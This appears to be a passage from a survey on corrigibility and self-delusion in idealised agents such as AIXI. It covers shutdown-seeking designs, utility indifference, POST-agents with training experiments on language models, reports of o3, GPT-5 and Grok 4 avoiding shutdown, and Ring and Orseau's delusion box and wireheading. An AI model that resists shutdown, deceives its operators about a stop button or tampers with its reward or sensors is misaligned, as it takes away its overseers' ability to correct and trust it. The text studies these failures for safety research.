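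Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this effect as a safety device. An agent with rewards between −1 and 0 would destroy itself once it was competent enough, rather than improve itself further. Nobody would have to list forbidden behaviours in advance. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a risk and would need a fairly safe way to end its own operation.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defend a related design in which the agent's goal is to be shut down. The main worry, raised by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) in *Corrigibility*, is that an agent unable to press its own off switch might do harm on purpose so that people press it. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious, because an agent that can reach the switch will press it. The worry seems strongest for an agent that learns to influence people before it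 can reach the switch.

### Survival as evidence of safety

AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to estimate its chance of dying. Its survival so far is evidence against a hypothesis with some chance of death at every step, but not against a program that halts only when an anvil falls.

Suppose one hypothesis gives the robot a 1 percent chance of dying at each step. A second gives it no chance of dying but makes the same predictions about what it will observe if it survives. Each step the robot survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous hypothesis by 0.99. Only the robot's death could raise those odds, and the robot can't learn from its own death. If the two hypotheses began equally likely, the dangerous one has a probability of about 0.7 percent after the robot survives 500 steps, even if it is true.

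Martin and colleagues prove that the odds of the true, risky environment against its safe twin never rise, and that in any computable environment, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying tends to zero along the course of action it follows. Watching anvils crush other computers doesn't change this, because the safe twin also predicts that those computers will be crushed. A prior that strongly favours the risky hypothesis delays the decline in the estimate but doesn't prevent it.

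The result doesn't extend to actions that AIXI avoids. In one example, the agent can stay where it is safely or jump off a cliff and die. AIXI never jumps, and the two hypotheses agree about staying put, so its experience provides no evidence that jumping is safe. It can remain convinced indefinitely that the jump would kill it. Its overconfidence therefore concerns dangers it faces regularly, such as a loose shelf that the robot passes every day.

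### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability has much to do with death. It comes from programs that stop producing output, and they know of no strong argument that such programs tend to stop where the agent is in danger. They propose treating it instead as the agent's ignorance about how to divide the missing 0.03 among the possible futures. The agent's beliefs then correspond to a set of probability distributions, each dividing the missing part differently.

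To calculate expected utility from such beliefs, they use the Choquet integral. For a utility function that is never negative, it is

∫ P(utility ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 upwards.

An ordinary expected value can be calculated the same way, by adding up the probability that utility reaches each level b. When some probability is missing, the formula counts only the probability that the agent's beliefs guarantee.

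Suppose a robot gives probability 0.5 to a future worth 6 and 0.3 to a future worth 2, with 0.2 missing, and no possible future is worth less than 1. Utility is certain to reach 1, which contributes 1. The guaranteed probability of reaching the levels between 1 and 2 is 0.8, which contributes 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. For the levels between 2 and 6 it is 0.5, which contributes 0.5 × 4 = 2. The total is 3.8. Giving the missing 0.2 to the worst possible future produces the same answer, since 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.8. In general, the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set.

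Reading the missing probability as ignorance often leads to the same choices as reading it as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two values are equal if no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward, because the worst continuation then gives a reward of 0 at every step. The values can differ if the lowest reward isn't 0. In the example with the dangerous action, the rewards are 1 and 2. If the missing probability means death, always taking the dangerous action is worth 2/3, so the agent prefers the safe policy, which is worth 1. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 at every step. This raises the value of the dangerous policy by 2/3 to 4/3, so the agent prefers it.

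Under the ignorance reading, subtracting a constant from every reward also leaves the agent's choices unchanged, because the constant applies equally to every possible future. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the robot again chooses between working for ten steps at 0.2 each and a future about which its beliefs give no information. Working is worth 2, and the unknown future is worth 0, the lowest possible total over ten steps. After subtracting 1 from every reward, working is worth −8 and the unknown future is worth −10, so the robot still prefers to work. An agent of this kind never gains by making its observations stop. The monotonicity principle, covered in a later section, has a similar effect in infra-Bayesian physicalism.

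Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. The agent could instead ignore the programs that have stopped and rescale the remaining predictions to add up to one. The dangerous policy is then worth 2, because the agent disregards the danger. The same beliefs can therefore make the same policy worth 2/3, 4/3 or 2. In this example the interaction really ends, so the death reading seems right and the ignorance reading leads the agent to take a bad risk. The ignorance reading is more plausible where a program stops for reasons unrelated to the agent's safety.

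The Choquet value also has a computational advantage. Under fairly mild conditions, a program can approach it through better and better underestimates, which generally isn't possible under the death reading when rewards can be negative. Wyeth and Hutter caution that this advantage doesn't directly improve the known approximations of AIXI.

Their framework also lets a designer assign a utility directly to every finite history, which makes the value of dying at each point explicit. They require the utility function to be continuous, meaning roughly that events far enough in the future make little difference to it. Without this condition there may be no best policy. For example, suppose an agent's only reward is 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it first takes action 1. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever receives nothing.

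### Avoiding ruin for ever

Designers often prevent endless delay by setting a final step or discounting later rewards, but the choice of horizon can be arbitrary. In *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers propose avoiding that choice by specifying states, called repellors, that the agent should stay out of. An action's liveness score is the probability that the agent will avoid all repellors forever after taking it.

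An agent's objective need not have a final step or destination. A game that John Conway introduced in 1982 illustrates this. An angel stands on an infinite grid and on each turn jumps to a square at most k squares away, counting a diagonal step as one. A devil then deletes one square. The devil wins if the angel has nowhere left to land, and the angel wins by moving for ever. An angel with k = 1 always loses against a good devil. An angel with k = 2 can survive for ever, though mathematicians took 25 years to prove it.

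Their probabilistic example is an insurance company that receives premiums at a constant rate and pays claims of random size at random times. The company is ruined if its capital falls below zero. Let u be its initial capital, c the premium income per unit of time, μ the average number of claims per unit of time, and 1/λ the average size of a claim. The probability that the company is ever ruined is

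ψ(u) = (μ / cλ) × exp((μ/c − λ)u).

With u = 1, c = 0.2, μ = 0.5 and λ = 5, this is 0.5 × exp(−2.5), or about 0.04, so the liveness score is 96 percent. Doubling the initial capital raises it to 99.7 percent. The company can survive indefinitely because premiums exceed claims on average, so its reserves tend to grow.

Zimmermann and colleagues also simulated 302 months of such a company, using German share prices from 1990 to 2015. The company survived when it held its reserves in shares, but with the same premiums and claims and its reserves in cash, it did better at first and was then ruined in month 273. A single simulated history doesn't establish that shares are the better policy, but it illustrates that avoiding risk now may increase the chance of ruin later.

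Liveness scores don't depend on a reward scale, so subtracting a constant from the rewards has no effect on them. But if a robot has at least a one-in-a-million chance of breaking down every day whatever it does, its chance of lasting for ever is zero under every policy, so careful and reckless robots get the same score. The survival agent, which a later section covers, avoids this problem by adding up weighted utility over the steps at which its code is intact. Liveness scores also don't distinguish between good and bad ways of surviving. Zimmermann and colleagues accept this limit and present repellors as a complement to positive goals.

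### Utility indifference

Operators who want to be able to switch an agent off need an objective that gives it no reason to resist or seek shutdown. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines people guarding an AI with explosives that they will use to destroy it if it turns against them. An ordinary agent that planned to turn against them would first try to disable the detonator. An agent that valued being destroyed and carrying on equally would have no reason to disable it.

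Armstrong's method adjusts the agent's utility function u without requiring anyone to understand it. Suppose some event X either triggers the explosives or doesn't. For each history up to X, let U₁ be the average utility of the futures in which it triggers them and U₀ the average of the others. The adjusted utility is

v = u − U₁ + U₀

for each future in which the explosives go off, and v = u for the rest. For example, if carrying on is worth 8 on average and destruction is worth 3, the method adds 5 to every future with destruction. Both branches are then worth 8 on average, so the agent gains nothing by changing the probability of X.

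Soares and colleagues explain why a fixed reward for shutting down isn't enough. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, shutdown is worth c, and the programmers press the button half the time. The agent could deceive them to reduce that chance to 10 percent, but this would lower the value of normal operation to 9. Deception is then worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, while honesty is worth 5 + 0.5c, so the agent does better by deceiving them if c is below 7.75. If it could instead raise the chance to 90 percent with the same loss, it would do better by doing so if c were above 10.25. As the loss from manipulation shrinks, the safe range for c narrows towards exactly 10. The agent's prospects also change while it operates, so a reward that was right at the start may soon be wrong.

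Their version of indifference therefore recalculates the payment for each first action a. The agent maximises one utility function, U_N, if nobody presses the button and another, U_S, which rewards shutting down, if somebody does. In the second case it also receives the correction

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a].

The correction depends only on the first action, so after a press the agent still does whatever U_S ranks highest, which is to shut down. Before a press, the pressed and unpressed branches are both worth E[U_N | not pressed, a]. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent won't give up any normal performance, however little, to change the chance of a press. It chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if it were certain that nobody would press the button.

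That false certainty causes one of the main problems, which Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose the agent observes the button and a coin toss together, and U_N is 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent just watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads and its expected utility is 10, so it builds the arm. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix this, but they leave the details to future work. Armstrong recommended letting something like a quantum measurement decide X, so that its probability stays constant. That would stop the agent from linking shutdown to bad news, but a button that people press when they notice a problem can't meet that condition.

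They consider another problem harder to fix. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery and could include a stop function that slightly lowers the value of normal operation. With the function, normal operation is worth 9.9 and shutdown is worth 5, so the correction is 4.9. Without it, normal operation is worth 10 and shutdown is a disaster worth −1,000, so the correction is 1,010. The adjusted totals are 9.9 and 10, so the agent leaves the stop function out. Because the correction subtracts the shutdown utility, it fully offsets the loss when the agent makes its own shutdown worse. The reference page *utility indifference* warns generally against such formulas: "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function."

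Soares and colleagues report that a later version by Armstrong avoids the machinery problem but still makes the agent act on false beliefs and accept bad gambles. They also see a conflict between the requirements, because an agent that acts exactly like a U_N-maximiser until the button is pressed will not use any resources to keep itself, or the machines it builds, easy to stop.

### No preference between lives of different lengths

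*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) drops the assumption that an agent must be able to rank every pair of outcomes. Thornley proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is roughly one possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent ranks many pairs of lives of equal length, but has no preference between any two lives of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random.

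Lacking a preference in this sense differs from assigning equal utility. Someone may choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No utilities can represent this pattern, because plain mint and mint with chips would both have to equal pistachio. A POST agent lacks a preference between short and long lives in the same way, however good or bad those lives are, so its designer doesn't have to find a precise value for shutdown and keep it up to date.

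In practice an agent doesn't choose the length of its life directly. If it resists shutdown, it may fail, and if it cooperates, people may still leave it running, so either choice usually gives some probability to every length. Thornley argues that a competent agent with no preference between several outcomes won't sacrifice anything to make one of them more likely. It follows that a POST agent won't sacrifice anything to shift probability between lengths, a property Thornley calls Neutrality.

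Thornley's example is a badly trained agent that cares only about paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip now and has a 0.1 probability of surviving to make 2 more. If it resists, it makes none now but has a 0.9 probability of surviving to make 2. The expected totals are 1.2 for allowing and 1.8 for resisting, so an agent that maximises expected paperclips resists. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip rather than 0 in a short life and 3 rather than 2 in a long one, so it allows shutdown even though its goal is wrong.

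A stronger condition, Neutrality+, covers cases in which one option is better for a short life and another for a long one. For each option, the agent adds up the expected utilities for every possible length of life, ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose an agent can earn its user 1 dollar now and nothing later, or nothing now and 3 dollars later. Adding the short-life and long-life values gives 1 + 1 = 2 for the first option and 0 + 3 = 3 for the second, so the agent chooses the second. It behaves roughly like a person who takes death into account when planning but is certain that they can't change its probability.

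One objection is that others could exploit the gaps in such an agent's preferences. It might trade mint with chocolate chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something it likes less than what it started with. Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan at the start and keep to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but a designer only needs it to be possible.

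A more serious objection is that surviving can give the agent evidence about its own power. Suppose that successfully resisting shutdown would be evidence that the agent is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips later instead of 2. Resisting now scores 0 + 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3, so an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ resists. Thornley replies that surviving after very little resistance would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would then prefer to resist with almost no effort, and would almost certainly fail. This makes successful resistance less likely, but the reply depends on what the agent believes about its own power and about the people overseeing it.

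A neutral agent might also build helpers that resist shutdown. Thornley answers that the easiest helper to make is an exact copy, which would also be neutral, and that making a capable helper without neutrality would probably require a new training process that people could watch for. This reply is weaker if the agent can already run other capable programs.

### Experiments with neutral agents

Thornley and coauthors introduced a training method in 2025 and tested it on very simple agents. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen and colleagues, 2026) extends the tests to neural networks. In training, the agent plays the same small game 32 times. The more often it has chosen a game length, the less reward it receives for choosing that length again. Because it can't remember its earlier choices, it does best by choosing a length at random and then performing as well as possible within that length.

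In the games, agents collected coins on a grid and could press a button to delay shutdown. The researchers measured neutrality by how evenly an agent spread its choices over the available game lengths, with a maximum of 1 for two lengths. They measured usefulness by the share of available coins the agent collected, given the length it had chosen. On new grids, two standard training algorithms both produced agents with neutrality of 0, and with usefulness of 0.67 and 0.64. With the new reward, the same algorithms produced agents with neutrality of 0.75 and 0.77, and usefulness of 0.74 for both.

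The researchers also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts. Each prompt offered a short run and a long run, each with a better and a worse result. On 500 new prompts about other kinds of tasks, Qwen's average probability of choosing a long run fell from 0.995 to 0.487, and Llama's from 0.789 to 0.502. Both models almost never chose the worse result for either length.

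A harder test measured whether the models would give up some score to influence when they are shut down, a choice the training prompts never covered. In one prompt, the model is writing a mayor's speech. It has a 60 percent chance of being shut down early, in which case the speech scores 4, and a 40 percent chance of being shut down later, in which case the speech scores 9. It can change these chances to 30 and 70 percent, but each score then falls by 1. The change raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, so an agent that maximises expected score would make it and a neutral agent would not.

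| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before → after training | Prompts on which this was the likeliest choice, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 → 0.30 | 59% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.42 → 0.23 | 53% → 0% |

Full Neutrality would require probabilities of 0 in every case, so the training only partly worked. Llama also became less likely to choose to influence shutdown in control prompts where doing so improved the score for every length, so some of its change seems to be a general avoidance of that option. Qwen's responses to the controls were closer to what Neutrality predicts. An earlier experiment explicitly told a smaller Llama model that it could influence a human overseer to delay shutdown, and training reduced how often it did so from 91 to 47 percent. All of these models chose from written options, and none had to carry out a plan to avoid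 being switched off.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutrality reduces performance too much. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a two-step game, or 100 coins if it presses a button that extends the game to five steps. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 100. An agent trained to choose lengths at random gets 50.5 on average, yet its usefulness score is perfect because usefulness is measured separately for each length. The loss grows without limit as the long game becomes more valuable.

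Cullen and colleagues accept that total coins would be closer to what usefulness ordinarily means. They don't use this measure because a high score would require a preference for longer lives, which the training aims to remove. Thorstad is right about the drawback, but the people running the agent can avoid much of it by deciding themselves how long it should run. The drawback remains when a longer run would be worthwhile and the agent is better placed than they are to know this.

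Thorstad also doubts that designers need to accept this drawback to prevent a catastrophe. An agent whose goals give any weight to what people want could treat an urgent request to stop as evidence that continuing would be harmful. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through mathematics problems and were told partway that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting entirely once the instruction explained how to shut down. The models in these experiments had little reason to avoid shutdown beyond finishing a list of problems,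 so the results are weak evidence about an agent whose goals give it a strong reason to keep running.

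## Utility functions defined on what the agent observes

If the storeroom robot's utility depends only on what it observes, it gains as much from a photograph of a clear floor taped over its camera as from a floor that is actually clear. In 2011 Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would choose to fake their observations in this way, and what would change if the agent could also be destroyed. Their paper and its companion on self-modification won that year's Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize. According to a LessWrong reference page, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, whatever its users were trying to train it to do.

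### Five agents

Ring and Orseau compare five agents that choose actions by the same recursive calculation and differ only in their utility and horizon functions.

| Agent | Utility at each step | Weight on future steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward contained in the observation, from 0 to 1 | 1 up to a fixed distance ahead, then 0 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations meet the goal, which can happen only once; otherwise 0 | Halves with each step |
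| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted the observation correctly; otherwise 0 | Same as reward-seeking |
| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the prior probability of the history so far | 1 for a single step a fixed distance ahead; 0 for all others |
| Survival | 1 if its code is identical to the original; otherwise 0 | Same as reward-seeking |

Ring and Orseau call the reward-seeking agent the reinforcement-learning agent, and AIXI is the special case that uses the Solomonoff prior. The knowledge-seeking agent maximizes its utility by making its history as improbable as possible under its prior. A history has a low prior probability if most of the agent's initial hypotheses fail to predict it, so the agent rules out as many hypotheses as it can by seeking such a history.

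For example, suppose the agent starts with eight equally likely programs for its environment, and each of its next three observations rules out half of those that remain. The probability of the history falls from 1 to 1/8, so the agent's utility rises from −1 to −1/8. If it instead spends three steps looking at something that all eight programs predict, its utility stays at −1.

### The delusion box

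Ring and Orseau use a delusion box to represent the photograph and every other way an agent can tamper with its own inputs. The box sits between the agent's sensors and the ordinary world, which they call the inner environment. Each action consists of an ordinary action for the inner environment and a program for the box. The inner environment produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. Initially the program passes everything through unchanged. The inner environment doesn't receive the program, so it can't respond to how the agent uses the box.

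The agent doesn't know at first that there is a box. Ring and Orseau assume it has explored long enough to assign the box's existence a probability P high enough for their arguments to hold.

A reward-seeking agent can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. Measured as an average per step, using the box is worth at least P, because it yields 1 if the box exists and no less than 0 if it doesn't. Let r be the average reward the agent expects without using the box, in a world that has one. In a world without a box, honest work can't yield more than 1. Honest work is therefore worth at most

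P × r + (1 − P) × 1 = 1 − P(1 − r).

The agent will use the box once P exceeds this value. Rearranging P > 1 − P(1 − r) gives

P > 1/(2 − r).

If honest work earns an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or two thirds. If it earns 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91. These figures are upper limits because they are calculated as if honest work would earn the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. If honest work earns 0.5 whether or not there is a box, the agent does better using the box when P is above one half.

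If r is below 1, so is the threshold, and the agent passes it once it has enough evidence that the box exists. Hibbard (2011) points out in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the argument doesn't depend on how the agent calculates its probabilities. A better predictor would therefore have the same incentive, and would probably discover the box sooner. Building the agent as a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change increases its expected utility, wouldn't help either, because using the box does increase its expected utility.

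*AIXIjs* (2017) illustrates the same choice in a simulated grid. One tile lets the agent modify its sensors so that every reward becomes the largest whole number that JavaScript can safely represent, about 10^16. Without a cap on rewards, the agent has reason to try the tile even if it has very little confidence that the tile works. If normal play gave a reward of 100 per step and a failed attempt gave nothing, the attempt would be worthwhile at any chance of success above one in a hundred trillion.

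The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal to falsify. Its utility function is a fixed test of its observations, but the agent can use the box to produce observations that pass. Suppose the shortest passing sequence is n observations long, and the agent would need L steps to reach the goal without the box. Each step halves the weight, so using the box is worth at least P × 2^(−n) and reaching the goal without it is worth 2^(−L). The agent uses the box once P exceeds 2^(n − L). If a single picture of a clear floor passes the test and clearing the floor takes ten steps, the threshold is 1/512. The agent has no reason to use the box if it can reach the goal just as quickly without it.

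A prediction-seeking agent can use the delusion box to make its observations easy to predict. If each observation is a single bit, every wrong prediction rules out at least half of the agent's remaining hypotheses by weight. An environment with prior probability 2^(−1,000) therefore causes at most about 1,000 errors before the agent learns it. Learning only that the environment contains some delusion box takes fewer errors, because many environments contain one and their combined probability is higher. If that combined probability is 2^(−30), about 30 errors are enough. The agent can then program the box to output zeros forever and predict every one correctly.

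The box is much less useful to the knowledge-seeking agent. The agent wrote the box's program, so it can't learn anything about the inner environment from the output. At best it can learn that a box exists, which leaves every environment containing one possible. To rule out more of them, the agent has to observe the inner environment. Ring and Orseau conclude that the best knowledge-seeking agent won't use the box consistently, though it might use it occasionally.

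They describe these results as statements and arguments rather than theorems and proofs. The argument about rewards is still hard to avoid within the model, since it requires only a working box and an unaltered reward below the maximum. The argument about knowledge requires more assumptions. Its agent plans with full knowledge of the true environment, but its utility still depends on the prior beliefs of an agent that hasn't learned anything yet. The argument also assumes that the box can't generate random observations.

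### When the environment can rewrite the agent

So far, using the box has posed no risk to the agents, because nothing could destroy them. Ring and Orseau next put the agent's code in the inner environment, which can read and change it. At each step the agent proposes the code to run next, and the environment returns the code that will actually run. The agent is still not fully embedded, because an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs the code.

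The survival agent's utility also depends on what it observes, because each observation includes its current code. The delusion box doesn't alter that part of the observation, so the agent can't fake its own survival. If it could, it might prefer a false report that its code was intact to protecting the code. A later section covers a related agent in the Game of Life that preserves a pattern of cells.

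Ring and Orseau describe an environment in which a survival agent stops exploring, even though knowing about dangers helps it avoid them. Action 1 is always safe, while action 0 deletes the agent's code for one step and then restores it. Once the agent is confident enough of this rule, it never takes action 0 again. If the rule changes immediately after the agent last tried action 0, it will never find out.

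The agent stops because action 1 already gives it the highest possible utility at every step, so new information is useful to it only if it prevents a future loss. Suppose another try shortens the agent's survival by one step if its belief is right, and extends it by at most 100 steps if the belief is wrong. The agent stops trying once its probability of being wrong falls below 1/101. The action it has given up might have led to a much safer place, or to a way of protecting its code from a danger it hasn't met yet.

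### Why a reward-seeking agent may act like a survival agent

A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can receive the maximum reward at every step as long as it keeps control of the box. The main remaining threat to its reward is a change to its code. Ring and Orseau argue that in one special case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like the best survival agent.

In this case only two programs can ever run. One is the original agent. The other is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. While the original program runs, it sets the reward to 1, since anything less would not be optimal. If the simpleton replaces it, the reward is 0. So the reward is 1 exactly when the original code is in control, which is also when the survival agent's utility is 1. The horizon functions are the same too, so both agents rank every plan in the same way. (Strictly,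 the reward depends on the code from the step before, so the two utilities are one step out of line.)

With more than two possible programs, the equivalence can fail. A bug fix reduces the survival agent's utility to 0, but the reward-seeking agent loses no utility if the new version still sets the reward to 1. The reward-seeking agent needs some program, not necessarily its own, to keep obtaining rewards. The companion paper's Simpleton Gambit, covered two sections later, concerns whether the agent would let itself become a simpleton in return for a high enough reward.

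The argument also assumes that the agent can still see the true reward and everything else in the inner environment. The box overwrites only the number that the agent counts as its reward, and the agent still receives the original information through the rest of its observation. The storeroom robot would set its reward to 1 and keep watching the shelf for loose boxes. If the box had to replace the whole observation, the robot could no longer see threats to its computer while using it, and would sometimes have to give up reward to look for them.

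The result also depends on the reward scale. The simpleton receives 0, the lowest reward, so no outcome is worse than losing control. Suppose instead that rewards run from −1 to 0, as in Martin and colleagues' proposal for an agent that destroys itself, and that a change to the code ends the interaction. Both the box and death would then give the agent 0 at every step. An agent with a reliable box would have no preference between them, and would no longer resemble a survival agent.

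Finally, the equivalence holds between agents that already know their environment. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to assume that learning agents will behave similarly, and identically in the limit, because they expect them to converge on the behaviour of fully informed agents. That is too optimistic, since Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, report that AIXI in general doesn't explore enough to reach the best behaviour even in the long run. Ring and Orseau's own survival agent, which gives up action 0 for good, can fail in the same way.

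The special case still shows that once a reward-seeking agent has secured its reward, it has a reason to protect whatever supplies that reward. The storeroom robot would guard its computer against falling boxes and against a technician who had come to take the photograph off the camera. It would have no reason to clear the floor unless the boxes endangered its computer.

Using the box conflicts more directly with staying alive for the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, because they generally have to replace their observations of the inner environment with false ones. Ring and Orseau think that a goal-seeking agent might first reach a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box for as long as it needs to. Or it might pursue its goal without the box, unless that was dangerous enough to make the box more attractive. This agent needs long-term survival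 less than the others do, since it can achieve its goal only once.

The prediction-seeking agent has a similar problem. In Ring and Orseau's special case for this agent, the simpleton passes on the inner environment's observations unchanged. Those are hard to predict, so the agent loses most of its utility if the simpleton takes over. To avoid that, it needs information about threats, but gathering the information means making prediction errors. Ring and Orseau compare both of these agents to drug users, who lose touch with the world. The reward-seeking agent can still see and reason normally.

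The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code, because it can't choose informative actions after losing it. But survival alone doesn't give it utility. Ring and Orseau argue this using a simpler surprise-seeking agent, which gets utility 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. If this agent spends 100 steps locked in a safe cupboard where it can predict everything, its total utility is 0, whereas a survival agent would get 100. So the surprise-seeking agent has a reason to leave, even at some risk. Ring and Orseau infer that the knowledge-seeking agent doesn't reduce to a survival agent either, though the threat of death makes it more cautious.

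### Is knowledge the right goal?

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best suited to artificial general intelligence, because it is the only one of their agents with a task beyond survival that behaves as designed. This inference has several weaknesses, the most direct being that noise also raises the agent's utility. The agent's utility is high when its history is improbable, and a history can be improbable because the agent has learned a lot or because it has been watching coin flips. Each flip of a fair coin halves the probability of the history, so after 100 flips the probability is at most 2^(−100), even though the agent has learned only how the coin landed.

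A random-number generator would therefore work much like a delusion box for this agent. Ring and Orseau avoid the problem by assuming that the environment is a deterministic program and that the delusion box runs ordinary code. In such a world, the agent can fail to predict an observation only if it is unsure which program the environment is.

Aslanides and colleagues tested knowledge-seeking agents in mazes on a 10-by-10 grid, averaging results over 50 runs. One of their agents has the same utility function as Ring and Orseau's. A tile in the maze dispensed a reward with probability 0.75 at each step. In one version, the agent was unsure only of the dispenser's location, so finding it removed all remaining uncertainty about the maze. The dispenser's random rewards were then the only thing the agent couldn't predict, so it stayed at the dispenser.

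Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repair the definition by setting the utility of an observation to the amount it reduces the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in. If the agent already knows that a coin is fair, seeing the next flip doesn't change its beliefs about the environment, so the utility is zero. They show that this agent doesn't treat noise as information, avoids traps it could never leave, and learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. In the maze experiments, it explored only slightly better than the noise-seeking agents when the dispenser's location was the only unknown, but much better when it also had to learn the layout. In one run with an unknown layout, it ignored the reward dispenser and had discovered over 90 percent of the maze by step 440.

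*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives an example in which an agent that wants improbable observations fails to seek knowledge, even without any noise, because its probabilities add up to less than one, the problem described in the previous section. Rescaling the probabilities avoids this, and both the original agent and the repaired one then learn to act almost optimally by their own standards in every deterministic computable environment. This result is better evidence for Ring and Orseau's view than their own argument about a fully informed agent.

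But these repairs only make the agent better at acquiring knowledge, which is rarely all that a designer wants. Hibbard objects that the knowledge-seeking agent's utility and horizon functions are very specialised, whereas designers need a way to avoid self-delusion that works for many goals. For example, the storeroom company wants a clear floor, but a knowledge-seeking robot might move the boxes to see what is behind them and then topple the shelves to see how they fall.

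In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard adds that a knowledge-seeking agent would still have reasons to protect itself and acquire resources, because better sensors and more computing power would help it learn. Ring and Orseau's agent behaves as designed only in that it pursues knowledge, and its designers could still object to how it does so or to what it neglects.

Hibbard suggests that an agent could start with a knowledge-seeking utility function and switch to one that expresses the designer's goal after learning a good model of its environment. This narrower role seems sensible, but the designer still has to write the later goal.

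### Preference solipsism

Researchers often call this kind of tampering wireheading, after experiments published in 1954 in which James Olds and Peter Milner put wires into rats' brains and gave the rats levers that switched on the current. Rats in such experiments preferred stimulating their reward centres to eating, to the point of starvation. Bensinger distinguishes this addiction from AIXI's behaviour, which he calls preference solipsism. A preference solipsist's final goals all concern its own state. An addict may lose sight of other things he still cares about, but AIXI's only goal is reward. Taking control of the reward is therefore not a mistake by AIXI's own standard, though dropping an anvil on itself usually would be.

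Bensinger explains how a computable version of AIXI might do this. Suppose it finds, while studying its hardware, a circuit that registers its reward, and notices that the circuit's state predicts the reward just as well as the events its programmers meant to reward. It then tries changing one without the other and finds that the reward depends on the circuit. The surest way to a high reward is now to control the circuit. The better the agent understands its own hardware, the harder it becomes for people to direct it with rewards. This understanding may keep a reward-seeking agent from destroying itself, but it doesn't make the agent care about the outside world.

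*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses the example of a chess judge to distinguish the reward that people intend from the reward that the agent observes. The judge awards 1 if the agent wins, −1 if it loses and 0 otherwise. If the agent rewires its sensor to always report 1, its observed reward no longer depends on the game. The judge's decisions still reflect what the designer wanted, but the agent's objective doesn't refer to them.

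One response is to put the source of reward inside the agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine that programmers press a reward button when AIXI does something they like, and that AIXI works out how to seize the button. The programmers could replace the button with a built-in box that judges what is happening and issues rewards. An agent whose goal is a high output from the box will try to hack it. But the agent could instead use the current box to rate the predicted outcome of each plan, and choose the plan with the highest rating. A plan to hack the box would then get a low rating, because the current box isn't designed to reward being hacked.

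This protects the rule that assigns utilities but doesn't guarantee that the rule receives accurate information. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent evaluates every plan with a built-in test that it never tries to change, yet it still uses the delusion box because the test depends only on observations. The utility functions on histories that Wyeth and Hutter allow in place of rewards have the same weakness if they depend only on observations. Demski and Garrabrant's proposal works only if its box evaluates predictions about the world itself, such as whether there are boxes on the floor.

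A history also contains the agent's actions, so a designer could in principle assign zero utility to every history in which the agent tampers with its camera. This would work if the designer could list every form of tampering, but the agent might use a photograph, a screen, a spliced cable or something nobody thought of. The same arm movement can also be legitimate work in one place and tampering in another, so the utility function needs a model of what the action does. Hibbard's model-based utility functions, covered in a later section, use the whole history to infer the state of the world and then assign utility to that state.

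### Why better sensors are not enough

Soares argues that designers cannot solve the problem in general by making observations so hard to fake that doing the intended task is always easier. He gives the example of an agent that receives rewards only when its video input shows smiling human faces. If the agent is capable enough, it will probably put a photograph of many smiling faces in front of the camera and make sure the photograph stays there.

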